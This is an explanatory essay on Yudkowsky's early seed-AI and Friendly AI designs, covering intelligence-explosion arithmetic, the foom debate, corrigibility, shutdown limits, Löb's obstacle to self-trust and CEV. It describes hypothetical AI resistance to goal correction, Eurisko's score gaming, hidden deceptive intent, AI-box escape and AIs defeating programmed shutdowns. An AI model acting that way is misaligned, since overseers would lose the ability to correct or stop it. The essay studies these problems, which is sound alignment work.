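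The Institute officially cancelled Flare in 2003, according to Timelines, and never built a working seed AI. In the 2002 draft, Yudkowsky had said he would try to build a mind as soon as the Institute found the money, but that same year he decided he was not ready to write one. The draft appeared as a book chapter in 2007. On his personal website, Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Nobody at the Institute had tested the five levels in a running program, so no experimental result supports or contradicts them.

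### When self-improvement fizzles and when it runs away

The argument about feedback outlasted these designs because it applies to any AI that can improve itself, whatever its design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated it as a question about returns on investment: if an AI uses its gains in intelligence to find further gains, how large are those further gains?

He borrowed a number, k, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For an AI, k can stand for the size of the further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky did not work out this simple case for AI, but if k stays constant and the first improvement has size 1, the total after n further rounds is

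1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ.

| k | Total after 10 further rounds | Total after 50 further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.95 |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 1,280 |
| 2 | 2,047 | about 2 million billion |

When k is below 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − k), which is 2 for the first row and 10 for the second. When k is above 1 and stays there, the total has no limit. Values of 0.9 and 1.1 give similar totals in the first few rounds, but the total for 0.9 eventually levels off while the total for 1.1 keeps growing.

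A constant k is a strong assumption, since the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose instead that k starts at 2 and falls by 10% each round. It drops below 1 in the eighth round, and the AI's total improvement levels off at about 107 times the first improvement. Depending on where the AI started, this could leave it stuck below the human level or take it far above, so a hard takeoff could happen even if growth eventually stops.

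The speed of a chain reaction, whether of neutrons or of an AI's improvements to itself, also depends on how long each round takes. The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. Without that delay, a reaction with the same k would have doubled every tenth of a second. If an AI's improvements had a k of 1.1, they would double in size about every seven rounds. That would take seven years if each round had to wait a year for new chips, but a week if the AI could finish a round each day by rewriting its software.

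Yudkowsky used the pile to describe three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. For example, an AI that puts in w units of mental work might get back only ln(w). If w is a million, the return is about 13.8, and reinvesting it raises the next return by only one part in a million. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up economic growth without any one AI pulling far ahead. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short.

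He thought the explosion was more likely. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on improving a brain did not seem to be collapsing. All the progress since then, from farming to computers, had come from people who could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected it to improve faster. In a footnote, he called the evolutionary part of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also indirect evidence, because it concerns natural selection acting on brains, and software engineers may run out of useful improvements earlier or later than natural selection did.

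### Hanson's case against a small group leaping ahead

Robin Hanson accepted that AI could transform the economy. He had predicted that the economy, which now doubles in size every couple of decades, would come to double every month to every year. But he doubted that one small project could bring this about alone, and he and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in late 2008. MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

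Hanson opened with UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools often improve one another for a while, but that these bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

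Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on this for years, and in 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was right about the technology and far ahead of nearly everyone else. Yet his tools did not make his own team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this happened because a useful tool needs a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

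He then listed conditions that affect how far a leader can pull ahead of its competitors. The lead is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, and smaller if information leaks, competitors share standards, or they need parts from each other. He thought the farmers and the first industrialists had gained less of a lead over their rivals than the earliest forms of life had, mainly because information leaked more easily by then, and he saw this as a good sign for AI.

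Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, among other things, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed that this, together with the way one success leads to another, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools improved his team's work but not their brains, while an AI could produce a better AI. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than teams of humans with tools did.

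Yudkowsky answered the Engelbart example better than the reasoning behind it. A program that redesigns itself does differ from an engineer with a better mouse. But if intelligence consists of a great many separate pieces, an AI made by a small team will lack most of them and will be a poor judge of what it lacks. Yudkowsky had written in 2002 that intelligence had no single essence and that even a primitive mind would need "a tremendous amount of functional complexity". That view was closer to Hanson's than to the idea that a handful of people could write a mind. The small-team plan also had to assume that a crude version of every piece would be enough to start the feedback.

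### How the two views compare with AI in 2026

Yudkowsky was right that programming would be one of the first things AI did well and that AI would use this skill to improve AI. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Hanson's example of Engelbart gave little reason to expect that a tool would help so directly to build its successor.

Hanson has been closer to the truth about who would run the loop. The leading systems come from companies that together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing. These companies build on a large body of shared research, and none has left all its rivals behind. Several are close together at the front, but leadership is still more concentrated than in an ordinary industry. Their systems learn most of their abilities from huge amounts of data, rather than being written level by level as Yudkowsky had proposed.

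The value of k is still unknown. Much of the recent progress comes from additional chips, money and people, so fast progress alone does not show that AI would keep improving if these stopped growing. Each round of improvement is also long while it depends on new data centers and months of training, but rounds could become much shorter if AI took over more of the work and found large gains in software alone. Yudkowsky's explosion could then still happen, but it would most likely start inside a very large company.

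The start-up Recursive Superintelligence, a newcomer built around his original idea, wants to build an AI that runs its own experiments, finds its own weaknesses and rewrites its own code. It raised $650 million in early funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, an announcement by GV, one of its investors. The sum suggests that even this approach now takes a great deal of money to try, though the investor's confidence isn't evidence that the method works.

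## The 2001 design for a Friendly goal system

A seed AI can rewrite its own code, including its goals, so its makers cannot write good goals into the program and expect them to stay there. Yudkowsky took up this problem in the longest chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. He assumed that the programmers would make mistakes about what goals the AI should have and how to represent them, so he tried to design an AI that would help find and correct those mistakes as it became more intelligent.

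He summed up Friendliness for human readers as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he did not mean to type that phrase into the AI. Most of the chapter is about how an AI could learn what Friendliness is from people who cannot define it exactly.

### One goal and everything that serves it

The AI's single ultimate goal, or supergoal, would be Friendliness. Any other goal would be a subgoal, valuable only as far as the AI predicted that it would lead to Friendliness. For example, the AI would improve itself because a more capable Friendly AI could do more for people, not because it valued improvement for its own sake. Yudkowsky called this a cleanly causal goal system, which contains only supergoals, beliefs about what leads to what, and decisions.

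He illustrated it with an AI that has a camera, a microphone and a screen, and some reason to want a loud noise. During a thunderstorm, it notices that noise follows flashes of light. It assigns an 80% probability to the idea that flashes cause noise. If they do, a flash should produce noise 95% of the time. If a noise is worth 100 points, flashing the screen is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76 points, and uses up 1 point. The AI flashes the screen and hears nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence, the probability that flashes cause noise falls to about 17%, and after a second failure to 1%. Another flash is now worth slightly less than the point it would use up, so the AI stops. An AI that came to value whatever it associated with noise would go on flashing the screen.

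The same arithmetic can make an AI persistent. Suppose the programmers tell it, with 98% confidence, that exploring pays off only once in a thousand tries but is then extremely valuable. After 1,694 failures in a row, the AI would still be 90% confident in the claim, and its confidence would fall to 10% only after 6,086. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI could be as curious as a human without valuing curiosity for its own sake.

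Yudkowsky thought it very dangerous to turn a subgoal into a supergoal. People who want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, want it for some further purpose and would not kill anyone to get it. An AI with the proof as its only supergoal would have no such purpose or limit, and might convert the solar system into computers to find it.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

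A single supergoal must be stated all the more carefully, and an AI with an ordinary goal system resists correction. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and its programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that it will work towards all three if it keeps them, but towards only two after the deletion. The deletion is a loss by the AI's present goals, so the AI has a reason to prevent it.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with the example of a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who protests that this is not what "love" meant. The AI answers that changing its goals would make the copies less likely. In the next version, the programmer tries to fix this by making the AI maximize his satisfaction with its goals, and the AI offers to rewire his brain so that he is satisfied.

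Yudkowsky's solution was external reference semantics, under which the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. An AI that aims at whatever its "Friendliness" file contains can succeed by editing the file, and one that aims at the file's current description will defend that description against its own programmers. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to aim at what the description imperfectly describes, so that it would treat a programmer's protest as evidence that the description was wrong.

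In his numerical example, the AI is 90% sure that a plan is Friendly. It believes that the programmers would object to 90% of unFriendly plans but to only one Friendly plan in 10,000. If they object, the probability that the plan is unFriendly rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%.

The AI also has a reason to ask before acting. In the last version of the mommy-and-daddy story, it reasons that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake, so it checks with the programmer.

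Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals was not enough. In a carelessly built system, the signals that adjust the goals would become the real goal, and the AI would try to produce those signals. To avoid this, the AI would need a concept of Friendliness as something beyond what the programmers type. He described how such an AI would behave but said much less about how to program it.

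### Correcting the programmers' reasons and their code

An AI that learns from its programmers' statements may eventually ask where the programmers got their opinions. Yudkowsky called the causes of a person's moral opinions "shapers". Shapers include explicit principles, such as the equality of all people, and habits of thought, such as expecting a reason for any exception. An AI with shaper/anchor semantics would learn these causes as well as the opinions they produce.

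In one of his examples, somebody proposes that an AI should give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P, on the grounds that they are responsible for 90% of all mime performances. If a programmer gave this instruction, an AI that had learned only conclusions would have to accept or reject it whole. An AI that understood shapers could keep the principle that unequal treatment needs a justification, find that the claim about mimes was false, and drop the instruction.

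An "anchor" is for when the programmers feel sure of a judgement but not of their reasons. They might tell the AI that an action is wrong and give an argument that later turns out to be bad. The AI would then look for a good reason that the programmers had only dimly understood, rather than immediately conclude that the action was acceptable.

Causal validity semantics extended this treatment to the AI's own code. The AI would regard each line as evidence of what its programmers had intended, and would try to undo anything that had distorted that intention. Yudkowsky compared this to typing "friendly" and getting "frqendly". A typist would correct the typo unless there were some reason to think the new word was better. Likewise, if a bug or a stray burst of radiation changed one of the AI's goals, the AI would see no reason to keep the change. A programmer also could not make the AI crave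 ice cream by editing its code, unless telling it to crave ice cream would have worked too.

This was also the remedy for errors in the architecture. If the programmers realised that they should have designed the whole goal system differently, the AI should be able to agree and rebuild itself. In an email to the SL4 list on 23 June 2002, Yudkowsky imagined an AI objecting that if its foundations were wrong, they would make it feel certain that it was right, and no advice added on top would help. The programmer replies that if the AI gives way to programmers who are wrong, it can probably put things right later, but if it defies programmers who are right, the damage may be permanent. The AI accepts this, and adds that if the programmers try to win an argument by contradicting their earlier advice about recognising mistakes, they are probably the ones in error.

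The scheme is circular, because the AI has to use its present philosophy to judge that philosophy. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and said he was "slightly shaky" on part of the answer. He relied on the AI having so many interlocking principles, including a dislike of circular reasoning, that it would use the others to identify and reject an arbitrary one. This would deal with an isolated error, but might miss one that affected most of the principles.

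### Whose morality the AI would learn

Yudkowsky did not want the future to depend on which programmers finished first. In the 2002 email, he said the central problem was to find a method that would lead any team's AI to the same result, whatever the team believed at the start. The AI would work back from its programmers' opinions to the mental machinery that nearly all humans share, and rebuild its morality from there.

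Yudkowsky expected selfishness to cancel out when the AI added everyone's motives together, because each person's selfishness favours a different person. Altruistic motives would reinforce one another, since they point in roughly the same direction. If one child wants all of a candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, he thought the fair answer was still half each, rather than a compromise that gives the greedy child three quarters.

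Biases cancel out only if they differ from person to person. If most people undervalue animals, for example, combining their views preserves the mistake. A correspondent on the list asked for evidence of a shared human moral psychology. Yudkowsky cited an argument from evolutionary psychology that complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. He acknowledged that he had not identified a specific set of moral traits, and left that work to the AI.

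### Unity of will instead of laws and locks

Yudkowsky thought that laws like Asimov's could not constrain an AI able to change any part of itself. Each law would need another to protect it, and the programmers would have to fear every increase in the AI's intelligence. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. He planned on the assumption that nobody could confine a superintelligence by force. He later ran the AI-box experiments, role-plays about whether a confined AI could talk its way out.

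Yudkowsky had one piece of evidence from a real program, Lenat's Eurisko, which could modify its own rules. Eurisko once produced a rule that earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat stopped this kind of cheating by putting a small part of the code where the program could not change it. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI too, but not for one that would eventually redesign everything.

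Yudkowsky wanted "unity of will", meaning that the AI and an idealised version of its programmers would want the same things for the same reasons. If somebody deletes a fast sorting algorithm, a capable seed AI will write another because it understands what the algorithm is for, and he thought safeguards should work the same way. An AI judging another new, untested AI would presumably recommend precautions, and he argued that an AI without a human's bias in its own favour would recommend the same precautions for itself.

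One such precaution was a "flight recorder", a record of everything that entered the AI. The programmers could use it to reconstruct the AI's state at any moment and search for an intention to deceive them. Checking an AI's whole history would take as much computing as the AI had used since it began, and Yudkowsky did not expect the Institute to be able to afford a flight recorder at the start. A cheaper version was a readable log of the AI's thoughts, kept where the AI could not alter it. The AI would help build the log while it was still Friendly, as protection against what it might become. Yudkowsky recognised that this would work only if an intention to hide something appeared in the log, in a form people could recognise, before the AI acted on it.

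### Controlled ascent

Even a cooperative AI might improve too quickly for its makers to follow. Yudkowsky therefore proposed counting the improvements it made without supervision. After 50,000, the AI would stop improving itself and call the programmers. The later limits were backups in case it didn't stop: at 51,000 it would put itself into stasis, and at 51,050 a programmed shutdown would take effect.

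The time this gives the programmers depends on how fast the AI improves itself. At a thousand improvements a day, it would reach the first limit after 50 days, and the programmers would have about another day before the shutdown. At a thousand a second, it would reach the limit in 50 seconds, and the shutdown would follow about one second later. Nobody could intervene in that second, so the last two steps have to be automatic.

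The number of improvements is also a poor measure of danger, since one major discovery could matter more than 50,000 small adjustments. By Yudkowsky's own argument against Asimov's laws, a programmed shutdown cannot stop an AI that wants to avoid it and is free to rewrite the code. The limits could catch a well-meaning AI that had miscounted or failed to notice how fast it was changing. They would help against a hostile AI only if it was not yet intelligent enough to remove them.

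### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

If all went well, the seed AI would become a Transition Guide, a superintelligence that would help humanity through the change its own arrival had caused. It might then become the Sysop, the operating system for the solar system. Just as a computer's operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory, the Sysop would stop people from harming others against their will. It would otherwise leave them to live as they chose. Yudkowsky called it a guardian of destiny rather than a participant. He did not think a human mind would make a good starting point for a Sysop, but he volunteered his own in case the project needed it, preferably after making a copy.

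Yudkowsky argued for a single guardian on the grounds that one of many independent superintelligences would eventually turn aggressor. That becomes more likely as new ones appear. If each has a 1% chance of becoming an aggressor, there is a 63% chance of at least one among a hundred. But the aggressor would also have to win, and the others might stop it together. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Yudkowsky argued that a community of Friendly AIs could police itself and catch any member whose goals had begun to drift. Such a community might also contain an outsider. His conclusion therefore depends on attack being easier than defence, or on the defenders being too slow to cooperate.

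A Sysop would also be the only one able to correct a mistake in its goals, which is why so much of the design concerns errors that the programmers had not foreseen.

### Where the design breaks and what came back

All these mechanisms require a mind that people can read. The AI must store its goals separately from its beliefs, trace each subgoal back to Friendliness, and recognise which of its concepts refer to its programmers. Yudkowsky expected to build such a mind from his own theory of intelligence, which nobody turned into a working program. The leading systems of 2026 have no explicit goal system that a programmer could inspect and edit.

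Even on Yudkowsky's own assumptions, timing was a problem. Moral philosophy is difficult, and he warned that an AI's understanding of shapers might still be "basically useless" when a hard takeoff first became possible. The AI would then be relying on its programmers' provisional goals at the most dangerous moment.

In the June 2002 email, Yudkowsky was still "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable, because the AI should be able to recognise as wrong anything he could imagine going wrong. He had thought so since 2000, and remarked that two years was a fairly good record by his standards. By his later account, he changed his mind that same year. In May 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) updated the part of the theory that defined Friendliness. He later dismissed all his work up to 2002 as obsolete, which includes the rest of the design, but he was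 judging the whole period rather than any particular mechanism.

Some of the design's ideas outlasted it. AI safety researchers now use the word corrigibility for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and the AI that refuses to lose one of its three supergoals is an early example of why this is hard. Uncertainty about goals also returned, notably in the work of computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed that machines should be unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Charlie Steiner, in a comment on *AI Goal Alignment Entry* by ExCeph (2018), still listed both corrigibility and "the whole problem of external reference" among the unsolved technical problems.

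Yudkowsky's example shows why uncertainty alone does not make an AI corrigible. When the AI is 90% sure that its plan is Friendly, an objection from the programmers changes its mind almost completely. If it starts out 99.99% sure, with everything else the same, the objection lowers its confidence only to about 53%, and it may still think the plan worth carrying out. Yudkowsky wanted a mature AI to be able to overrule its programmers when it knew better. An immature AI that was confident for bad reasons could overrule them in the same way, so he told it to keep deferring for longer than seemed necessary.

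## Proving that goals survive self-modification

The 2001 design relied on the AI to find and correct errors in its own goals. But if an error affects the part of the AI that does the correcting, the AI may not notice it. Yudkowsky came to want the AI to establish before each rewrite, with nearly the certainty of a mathematical proof, that its next version would pursue the same goal.

An AI would normally have a reason to keep its goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared such an AI to Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. Yudkowsky used the same idea to answer people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint. He said that being able to change its goal does not give an AI a motive to do so. The argument assumes that the AI can predict what a rewrite will do, as Gandhi knows what the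 pill does. An AI that misjudges a rewrite could lose its goal while trying to keep it.

### Small risks over many rewrites

By the Institute's 2010 account, a seed AI might have to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without any of them being catastrophic. If each rewrite has an independent probability ε of corrupting the goal, the probability that the goal survives n rewrites is

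(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Risk per rewrite | Goal intact after 10,000 rewrites | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |

For an AI's goals to have a 99% chance of surviving a million rewrites, the risk of failure per rewrite must be about one in 100 million. Testing could hardly establish a risk that low, because the programmers would have to watch about 300 million rewrites without a failure to be 95% confident of it. The tested rewrites would also have to resemble those that a much more intelligent AI would make later.

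The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and constant, but they may be neither. A bad method of checking rewrites would probably fail repeatedly, while a good one might never fail, so a long run of successes would be some evidence that the method was good. The risk could also shrink as the AI became more competent. If it started at 1% and fell tenfold with each rewrite, the total would stay below 1.2% however many rewrites followed. The AI might also repair earlier mistakes, but only if it still had its original goal, since an AI whose goal had changed would have a reason to protect the new one. The argument therefore rules out methods with a constant, independent risk, but it does not show that every method short of proof has one.

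Proof appealed to Yudkowsky because it keeps the risk of error from accumulating with each rewrite. If the axioms are true and the proof checker works, every theorem it accepts is true. The axioms or the checker may still be wrong, but that is a single risk shared by all the rewrites. If there is a 5% chance of such a mistake and no other source of error, the goal has a 95% chance of surviving every rewrite, whether there is one or a billion. Yudkowsky later allowed that the eventual method might not use theorems, provided that it gave the same kind of lasting guarantee.

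Yudkowsky (2006) took as his model the way engineers verify computer chips. His example was a chip with 155 million transistors. Its makers cannot patch it after selling it, so they prove that the design is correct. A human engineer chooses the intermediate steps, a complex program fills in the formal proof between them, and a simple program checks every line. Humans alone would make mistakes in a proof of ten billion steps, and the theorem provers of the time would have too many possibilities to search. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI redesigning itself could combine human inventiveness with a machine's reliability.

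### What "provably Friendly" meant

The theorem would be about what the AI was trying to do. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Inspecting the program could not have shown that it would win, but might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Likewise, the Institute hoped to prove that each new version of a seed AI would pursue the same goal, given what it knew. A plan might still fail because the AI was mistaken about the world. The AI could learn from that failure and try again, whereas an AI that had lost its goal would have no reason to recover it.

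The proof would also not show that the goal was a good one. In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems:

- **Keeping the goal fixed.** The AI needs an "invariant", something that stays the same through every rewrite of its goal system. He called this "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".
- **Choosing something good for the AI to do.** CEV was his answer to this, and he ranked the problem as moderately hard.
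- **Specifying a goal that does not automatically kill everyone.** He called this the hard part. An AI that learned to make humans smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

A perfect proof could even make things worse by preserving a mistaken goal. Yudkowsky's list of easy ways to wipe out humanity included an AI that improved itself by deduction, with almost no chance of error, and kept a goal that its makers had misunderstood. In his 2006 chapter, he distinguished technical failure, in which an AI does not work as its makers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. The proof guards against one kind of technical failure but does not prevent philosophical failure.

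### The easy part becomes an open problem

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Institute still thought that theorists could work on the invariant by gradually extending toy models to more realistic conditions. Their example was the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

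By 2011 Yudkowsky was less confident. He said he could not formalize the argument about Gandhi's pill, because the standard mathematics of rational choice went into infinite loops when an agent changed the part of itself that made changes. He expected nearly all the difficulty to lie in finding the right theorem rather than in proving it. The problem became a large part of his work. Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, includes among his concerns a theory of agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code".

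One obstacle came from a result that the logician Martin Löb had published in 1955. Suppose that an AI reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action only when T proves that the action is safe. It now wants to build a successor that uses the same T and the same rule but finds proofs faster. The AI cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because it is not intelligent enough to work out in advance what they will be. It has to approve them all by a general argument:

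1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To conclude that the action really is safe, the AI needs the principle "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
3. The AI accepts only what T proves, so T itself must prove this principle for every action the successor might take.
4. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P.
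5. Let P be "this action is safe". If T proves the principle for every action, T proves that every action is safe, including poisoning the water supply.

A system that approves everything is useless, so a useful T cannot prove the principle, and the AI cannot approve a successor that reasons from exactly the same axioms as it does.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's discovery that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove P. This is the same as proving that the added assumption does not contradict T, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. The assumption that P is false therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

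A proof checker that the AI could not rewrite would not remove the difficulty. Many actions, such as storing fuel for a later task, are useful only because of what the AI will do afterwards. To approve such an action, the AI has to trust its own future decisions, which requires the same principle.

An AI that strictly follows the rule refuses to build the successor, so the obstacle does not make it dangerous. The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, expects something similar from real systems, for reasons that do not depend on Löb. An AI that understands the danger of a successor with different goals may decline to create one until it knows how to pass on its own. An AI that could improve itself before it could recognise this danger might go ahead, but Salib thinks the abilities are much more likely to arrive in a safer order. For the Institute, though, a cautious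 AI that stopped improving would have been a failure, because it would have left the race to less careful projects.

### The partial solutions of 2013

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each AI a stronger formal system than its successor has. If T₀ is the basic system, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI using T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀, and one using T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁. An AI that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a chain of 100 successors, but each can justify less than the one before, and the last cannot approve any successor at all. This is a poor foundation for a seed AI, which should become more capable with each rewrite.

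In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve very similar successors without this decline. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Herreshoff worked at Google and had long collaborated with Yudkowsky on mathematics. They refined the work at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013, and the mathematicians Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász joined them at the first.

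One technique puts an unspecified number, κ, into the axioms. An AI trusts its successor's proofs as if the successor's κ were one lower than its own. Because κ stays unspecified, the AI and its successor can use the same written axioms even though trust still falls by one at each step. This lets the AI approve a successor much like itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved that an agent can avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, because it was still unclear why a rational agent should reason in this roundabout way to trust itself. Their agents also operated in deterministic worlds, where each action has one definite result, though an agent might not know everything about its world. They had extended the work to probabilities only very crudely and still lacked a general rule for choosing actions under uncertainty. A real AI would need such a rule,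 since it can hardly ever prove that an action will succeed.

A second line of work began at the November 2012 workshop, where Christiano proposed using probabilities to give a mathematical system accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. This would avoid a limit proved by Alfred Tarski, that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is false".

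Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász replaced truth with probability. Their system can form a sentence G that means "the system gives G a probability below 50%". If the system gave G 40% and knew this, it would be certain that G was true and would have to give it 100%. If it gave G 60%, it would have to change that to 0%, because G would be false. The only consistent answer is exactly 50%, and the system must be unable to tell whether the probability is exactly 50% or slightly less, because otherwise it could again work out whether G was true. The four authors therefore let the system know its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly, and they proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities with this property exists. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

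The proof shows that such probabilities exist but gives no practical way to calculate them. It also does not show that an AI using them would choose to keep its goal. The result made it more plausible that an AI could reason about its own reliability without contradiction, but it fell far short of the guarantee the Institute wanted.

### Research since 2013

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An AI might therefore be able to place high confidence in its successor without proving that everything the successor proves is true. Armstrong did not show that such an AI would keep its goals.

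Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up the question twelve years later in *Understanding Trust*. They count an agent as trusting its future self if it does not prefer to modify that future self. They studied agents that follow updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. If such an agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once, and is rewarded only for its behavior, it gains nothing by rewriting itself. The proof is easy, but such an agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later one.

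Demski and colleagues' more realistic theorem covers an agent that makes one decision at a time and does not know what it will choose later. It requires strong assumptions. The agent has to judge correctly, or overestimate, how good its later choice will be, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. Each self-modification must change the agent's response to only one situation, and it must not force another self-modification. This last condition excludes the long chains of rewrites that made the Institute want proof.

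Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches, far from practical use. They also describe a weakness in logical induction, a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, which MIRI researchers published in 2016. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for a theory in which an agent should follow its earliest judgement. A later attempt to combine logical induction with this theory did not produce a theorem about trust.

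Yudkowsky was therefore badly wrong in 2004 about how difficult the invariant would be, though he may still have been right that specifying a safe goal was harder. After more than twenty years, even the theorem about an abstract agent is incomplete, and it would still be some way from a theorem about a program that anyone could run.

### Can anyone prove this about a real AI?

Many AI researchers thought the aim unrealistic, including Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a human-level AI safe. A proof applies to a mathematical model, but a real computer can malfunction, and people and economies do not follow known axioms. A more general objection comes from Henry Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behavior, even one as simple as multiplying numbers correctly.

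The Institute had good answers to some of this. Yudkowsky wrote that engineers do not need to predict every possible program, because they can choose a design they understand, just as a civil engineer only has to show that one particular bridge will carry 30 tons. The Institute had also said plainly that it could not guarantee outcomes, so the unpredictability of the world was no objection to what it hoped to prove. It expected strong guarantees only about the AI's motives, because code runs almost perfectly deterministically on a computer chip, and engineers can make the remaining hardware errors very rare.

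The reply is less convincing for minds that nobody wrote by hand. An inspector could tell what Deep Blue was searching for because its programmers had written the search and the rules for scoring positions. The leading systems of 2026 have no explicit goal system, so someone attempting a proof would not know what statement to prove. Better theorem provers do not solve this problem, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's expectation that choosing the theorem would be harder than proving it.

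A goal about people raises the same difficulty even in a readable program. Someone might prove that each version keeps the same definition of "human", but not that the definition picks out humans correctly when the AI meets something new, such as a simulated person. The 2001 design tried to handle this by treating the stated goal as evidence of what the programmers meant. A proof would then have to show that each new version interprets the evidence the same way, which is harder than showing that it keeps the same text.

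*Provably safe systems* (2023) brings back mathematical proof in a form that does not require anyone to understand the AI. It proposes that an AI supply a proof with every action it recommends, and that simple, reliable hardware check the proof before anyone carries out the action. The check works the same way whether the AI is well-meaning or hostile. But proving that an action stays within formal safety limits requires an accurate model of the physical and social systems that the action affects. The Institute had tried to avoid that requirement by proving something about the AI's motives alone.

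## Coherent extrapolated volition as the AI's goal

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal the AI should keep. CEV is what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky did not claim to know what that was. The AI would work it out from the minds of everyone alive, rather than from its programmers' opinions as in the 2001 design.

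### From a mistaken guess to a volition

Yudkowsky began with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but would not help him.

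The example becomes harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and somebody asks him what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have given up many of his present beliefs. Slightly different luck during that education might also have led him to write a different AI. Yet some of his present wishes already bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

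The AI would have to make such inferences about everyone. Yudkowsky defined the result in eight phrases, which he called poetic:

1. "Knew more": the AI corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's guess about the boxes.
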